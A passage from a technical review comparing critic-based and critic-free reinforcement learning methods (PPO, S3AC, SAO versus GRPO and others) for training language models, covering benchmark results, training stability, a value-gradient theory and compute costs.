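S3AC's group runs avoid this problem because both methods sample eight answers per prompt. But at 35 billion parameters, S3AC also used its critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. Without that selection, its best score was 79.0, which reduces its lead over GRPO from 4.1 points to 2.6. At 397 billion parameters, S3AC sampled prompts uniformly, so its 2.2-point lead there is better evidence that the critic's advantage estimates helped.

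One version of SAO used the new clipping but apparently not the special measures for training the critic. It averaged 80.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 79.6% for GRPO with the same clipping and 83.6% for the full method. Better critic training thus accounted for about two thirds of SAO's average lead over GRPO.

### Rare successes do not explain GRPO's losses

Pan and colleagues' results do not fit the explanation that GRPO loses to PPO because groups without successes give it no signal. Under that explanation, GRPO should do worst where successes are rarest. But it gained 11.8 points on WebShop, where the untrained model succeeded 2.5% of the time, and only 1.7 on Sokoban, where the untrained model succeeded 13.9% of the time.

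If every puzzle were equally hard, about 70% of groups of eight would be informative at a pass rate of 13.9%, compared with 18% at 2.5%. Differences between puzzles would lower both figures. Pan and colleagues also tested DAPO, with up to five rounds of sampling to fill each batch. DAPO reached only 16.2% on Sokoban, so a shortage of informative groups is unlikely to be the main reason GRPO failed there.

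The learning rate may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues chose the rate for each task by checking, with one seed, how much PPO improved on the untrained model, and then used the same rate for GRPO. The rate for Sokoban was four times the rate for Frozen Lake. It may have been too high for GRPO, whose advantages are larger because they are divided by the standard deviation, though Adam's rescaling would offset some of that. A few GRPO runs at lower rates would show whether it was too high.

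### The conflict over Frozen Lake

In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues found that PPO did better than GRPO on Sokoban and Bandit, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. They suggest that Frozen Lake's randomness makes it hard for a critic to estimate values, since similar positions can lead to very different outcomes, and that an unstable critic then disturbs the policy.

Randomness alone cannot explain the conflict between the two papers, because the ice was equally slippery in both. A move went in the intended direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise. Several other differences may have mattered:

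- **What the researchers measured.** Pan and colleagues report the best checkpoint, while Wang and colleagues looked at stability. A best-checkpoint score would have hidden PPO's collapse in the RAGEN run.
- **The critic's task.** Pan and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters and listed the coordinates of the agent, the goal and the holes. Wang and colleagues used one with 0.5 billion parameters and showed it a grid of symbols. The larger critic with explicit coordinates probably had an easier job.
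- **The restraints on the policy.** Wang and colleagues' basic runs had a KL penalty, which Pan and colleagues left out. Pan and colleagues also allowed larger increases in token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues made these two changes to PPO, its peak performance rose and collapse came later.

Prompt selection also affected PPO's stability on Frozen Lake. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 75% of prompts with the most varied rewards, PPO stayed stable until about step 140 instead of step 100. With 50%, it did not collapse. The random ice was the same in all these runs, so PPO could train stably despite it when the training data was better.

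Yet a similar filter hurt PPO in Pan and colleagues' setup. The filtered version kept PPO's learning rates and clipping but reached 35.9% on Frozen Lake, compared with 61.1% without the filter. Two critic-based runs differed this much, so one comparison of PPO and GRPO on this task is weak evidence about critics in general.

### When the runs separate

The lack of a critic would be a risk specific to early training if critic-free runs fell behind in the first updates and adding a critic prevented this. Most of the evidence suggests that the effect appears later.

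SAO and GRPO with the same clipping performed about equally at first and separated clearly only after about 400 training steps. That is 40% of the way through a run of about a thousand steps, but at 128 rollouts per step it is 51,200 rollouts, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used in its first hundred updates. Whether the separation came late therefore depends on the unit, but the critic gave no clear advantage during the policy's first few hundred updates.

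In the same setting, methods with and without a critic both failed early. Ordinary GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed after about 160 steps, and VAPO, which has one, collapsed after about 90. Both GRPO and SAO trained stably with SAO's stricter clipping, which guards against outdated rollouts, so outdated rollouts probably caused the collapses, rather than the lack of a critic.

At 35 billion parameters, the two critic-free methods compared with S3AC using one answer per prompt also failed after improving at first. By updates 536 to 608, after more than half a million rollouts, REINFORCE++ was answering only about 7% of its training prompts correctly. Its entropy had reached 10, equivalent to an even choice among 22,000 tokens. The policy had found plenty of successes before its output became nearly random, which is the opposite of settling too soon on one approach.

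Pan and colleagues' experiments with the baseline, described earlier, are the closest to a direct test of when in training a critic helps. PPO learned faster when it ignored its critic at first, while EVPO collapsed late in training when it used the critic too rarely.

Two policies may score the same at step 400 even though one has already lost the variety it will need at step 800, in which case adding a critic at step 400 would be too late. Li²SAO offers some evidence against such lasting harm, because it trained without a critic for about the first 140 steps and still stayed ahead of a run that relied on a new critic from the start.

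One result supports the idea that a critic helps early in training. When Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions graded with rubrics, BPCO, which uses a critic, learned faster than the critic-free Dr. GRPO, though Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. However, rubrics give partial credit, so the critic did not have to learn from only a few successes.

The timing evidence weakens the claim that critic-free training is risky specifically early on. Successes are scarce early in training, but that affects a new critic too. A good critic's advantage usually appears later, once it has enough data to evaluate partial answers. The evidence lacks a test at very low pass rates. Of the tasks with a reported starting score, only WebShop began below 10%, and the SAO model could already solve 80% of the AIME 2025 problems.

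### Why training can work without a critic

Classical reinforcement learning gives reasons to expect GRPO to struggle with long tasks, because it gives every action in an attempt the same credit. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), by de Oliveira and colleagues, tested GRPO in classical environments, where small agents learn from scratch. Pan and colleagues cite it as evidence that sharing credit this way works very badly in long tasks that do not end early. If an attempt continues long after a decisive mistake, the mistake and everything after it get the same score.

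Language models seem to tolerate shared credit much better. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose an explanation based on how training software computes an update. The software works backwards through the network from the final loss. Each token's calculation uses the internal states of earlier tokens through attention, so the backward pass carries a signal from later tokens to earlier states. At token t this signal is

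λₜ = ∂/∂hₜ Σ A · log π(token k), summed over all k ≥ t

Here hₜ is the network's internal state at token t and A is the advantage. (This λₜ is unrelated to the λ in GAE.)

The argument begins with an idealised model in which every step is smooth, so a small change in one state produces small changes in all later ones. In this model, the backward signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function, which is the direction of change in the state that would most increase the expected reward. A critic estimates the value itself, so on this account critic-free training already contains some of the information a critic would provide.

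Real tokens are discrete, which cuts one of the paths the signal would take in the smooth model. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the resulting error at each step by a constant times √(H / log |V|), where H is the policy's entropy and |V| is its vocabulary size. This bound is smallest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token, which is also when it explores least.

The argument does not fully explain why GRPO can do without a critic. PPO uses the same backward pass through the policy, so the signal from that pass cannot account for a difference between the two methods. GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the signal cannot identify which step went wrong, and it disappears when every answer in the group is wrong.

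A simpler explanation is that a critic mainly reduces noise, and large batches can do that too.

The second part of the paper is more relevant to exploration. It predicts that the gain from reinforcement learning is proportional to the strength of this signal multiplied by the "reachable headroom":

headroom = (1/α) · log(average of e^(αR)) − average of R

The headroom measures how much the policy could improve by making its existing good answers more likely, and α controls how much the best answers count. For rewards of 0 and 1 with α = 1, the headroom is 0.12 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.007 at 1% and zero if the policy never succeeds. By this measure, a run with very few successes has little to gain at first, whatever baseline it uses.

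Asadulaev and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its original training. They trained each with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The predicted gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual ones. But the task was only to copy one of the labels A to D, so the answer was one token long and the experiment could not test credit assignment across a long response. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which is never exactly zero.

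### What a critic costs

S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per policy update than GRPO because it also trains and runs a critic. In the time GRPO needs for 1,520 updates, S3AC could complete only about 1,090 to 1,200. A comparison at equal time would stop S3AC earlier, and its lead might shrink.

This figure appears to leave out the critic's preparation. In one test, Shen and colleagues pretrained the critic on 327,680 rollouts, while the policy trains on about 778,000 rollouts in a run of 1,520 updates with groups. A team without stored rollouts from earlier experiments would have to generate them to pretrain the critic.

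Memory is the other main resource to compare. Compared with ordinary PPO, AsyPPO's small critics cut peak memory by 20% and step time by about 20 seconds, bringing both close to GRPO's levels. Methods that switch between baselines, such as EVPO, still need both repeated rollouts and memory for the critic.

A critic can also save computation. It makes training with one answer per prompt practical, so the software does not have to wait for the slowest answer in a group. This matters most for agents whose attempts vary widely in length. BPCO and SAO matched the number of rollouts but did not report total computation, so it is unclear how often a critic saves more computation than it uses.

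### Which conditions favour which method

A critic is the better choice for long responses and tasks with many turns, if developers can train it well. In Shen and colleagues' group runs, the critic led by 0.6 points for a model whose answers averaged about 900 tokens, 1.9 points at about 12,000 tokens and 4.1 points at about 24,000. The models also differed in size and training data, so length may not be the only reason the lead grew. For short answers with a single final check, GRPO is simpler and performs almost as well.

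When pass rates are very low, developers should find a way to produce successes before deciding whether to use a critic. On Sokoban, Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate 1,000 solutions found by a search program. The model solved 74.6% of the test puzzles, compared with about 20% for their best reinforcement learning method, which had a critic. When pass rates are moderate, group comparisons provide a usable signal immediately, and developers can train a critic at the same time.

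Randomness in the environment makes a good critic more valuable but also harder to train. Suppose a lucky slip on Frozen Lake raises an agent's chance of success from 20% to 70%, and the agent then reaches the goal. With a fixed baseline of 0.2, every move gets an advantage of +0.8. An accurate critic gives the moves after the slip only about +0.3, because its baseline has already risen to 0.7. An inaccurate critic adds its own errors to the noise from chance. Testing the critic before relying on it therefore matters most in random environments.

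A critic is most useful when each prompt allows only one attempt, as with live users or tasks that the software cannot reset. Hou and colleagues replaced SAO's critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ended at 79.8%, slightly below the starting score. In a simulated writing task where the preferred style changed during training, SAO adapted faster than a method that used a running average of recent rewards.

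Even here, critic-based training does not always score higher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and one answer per prompt, the critic-free method FlashREINFORCE averaged 30.4, slightly ahead of S3AC at 29.8. If a team can sample 8 or 16 answers per prompt, the case for a critic is weaker still, and GRPO with matched clipping is a sensible first run.
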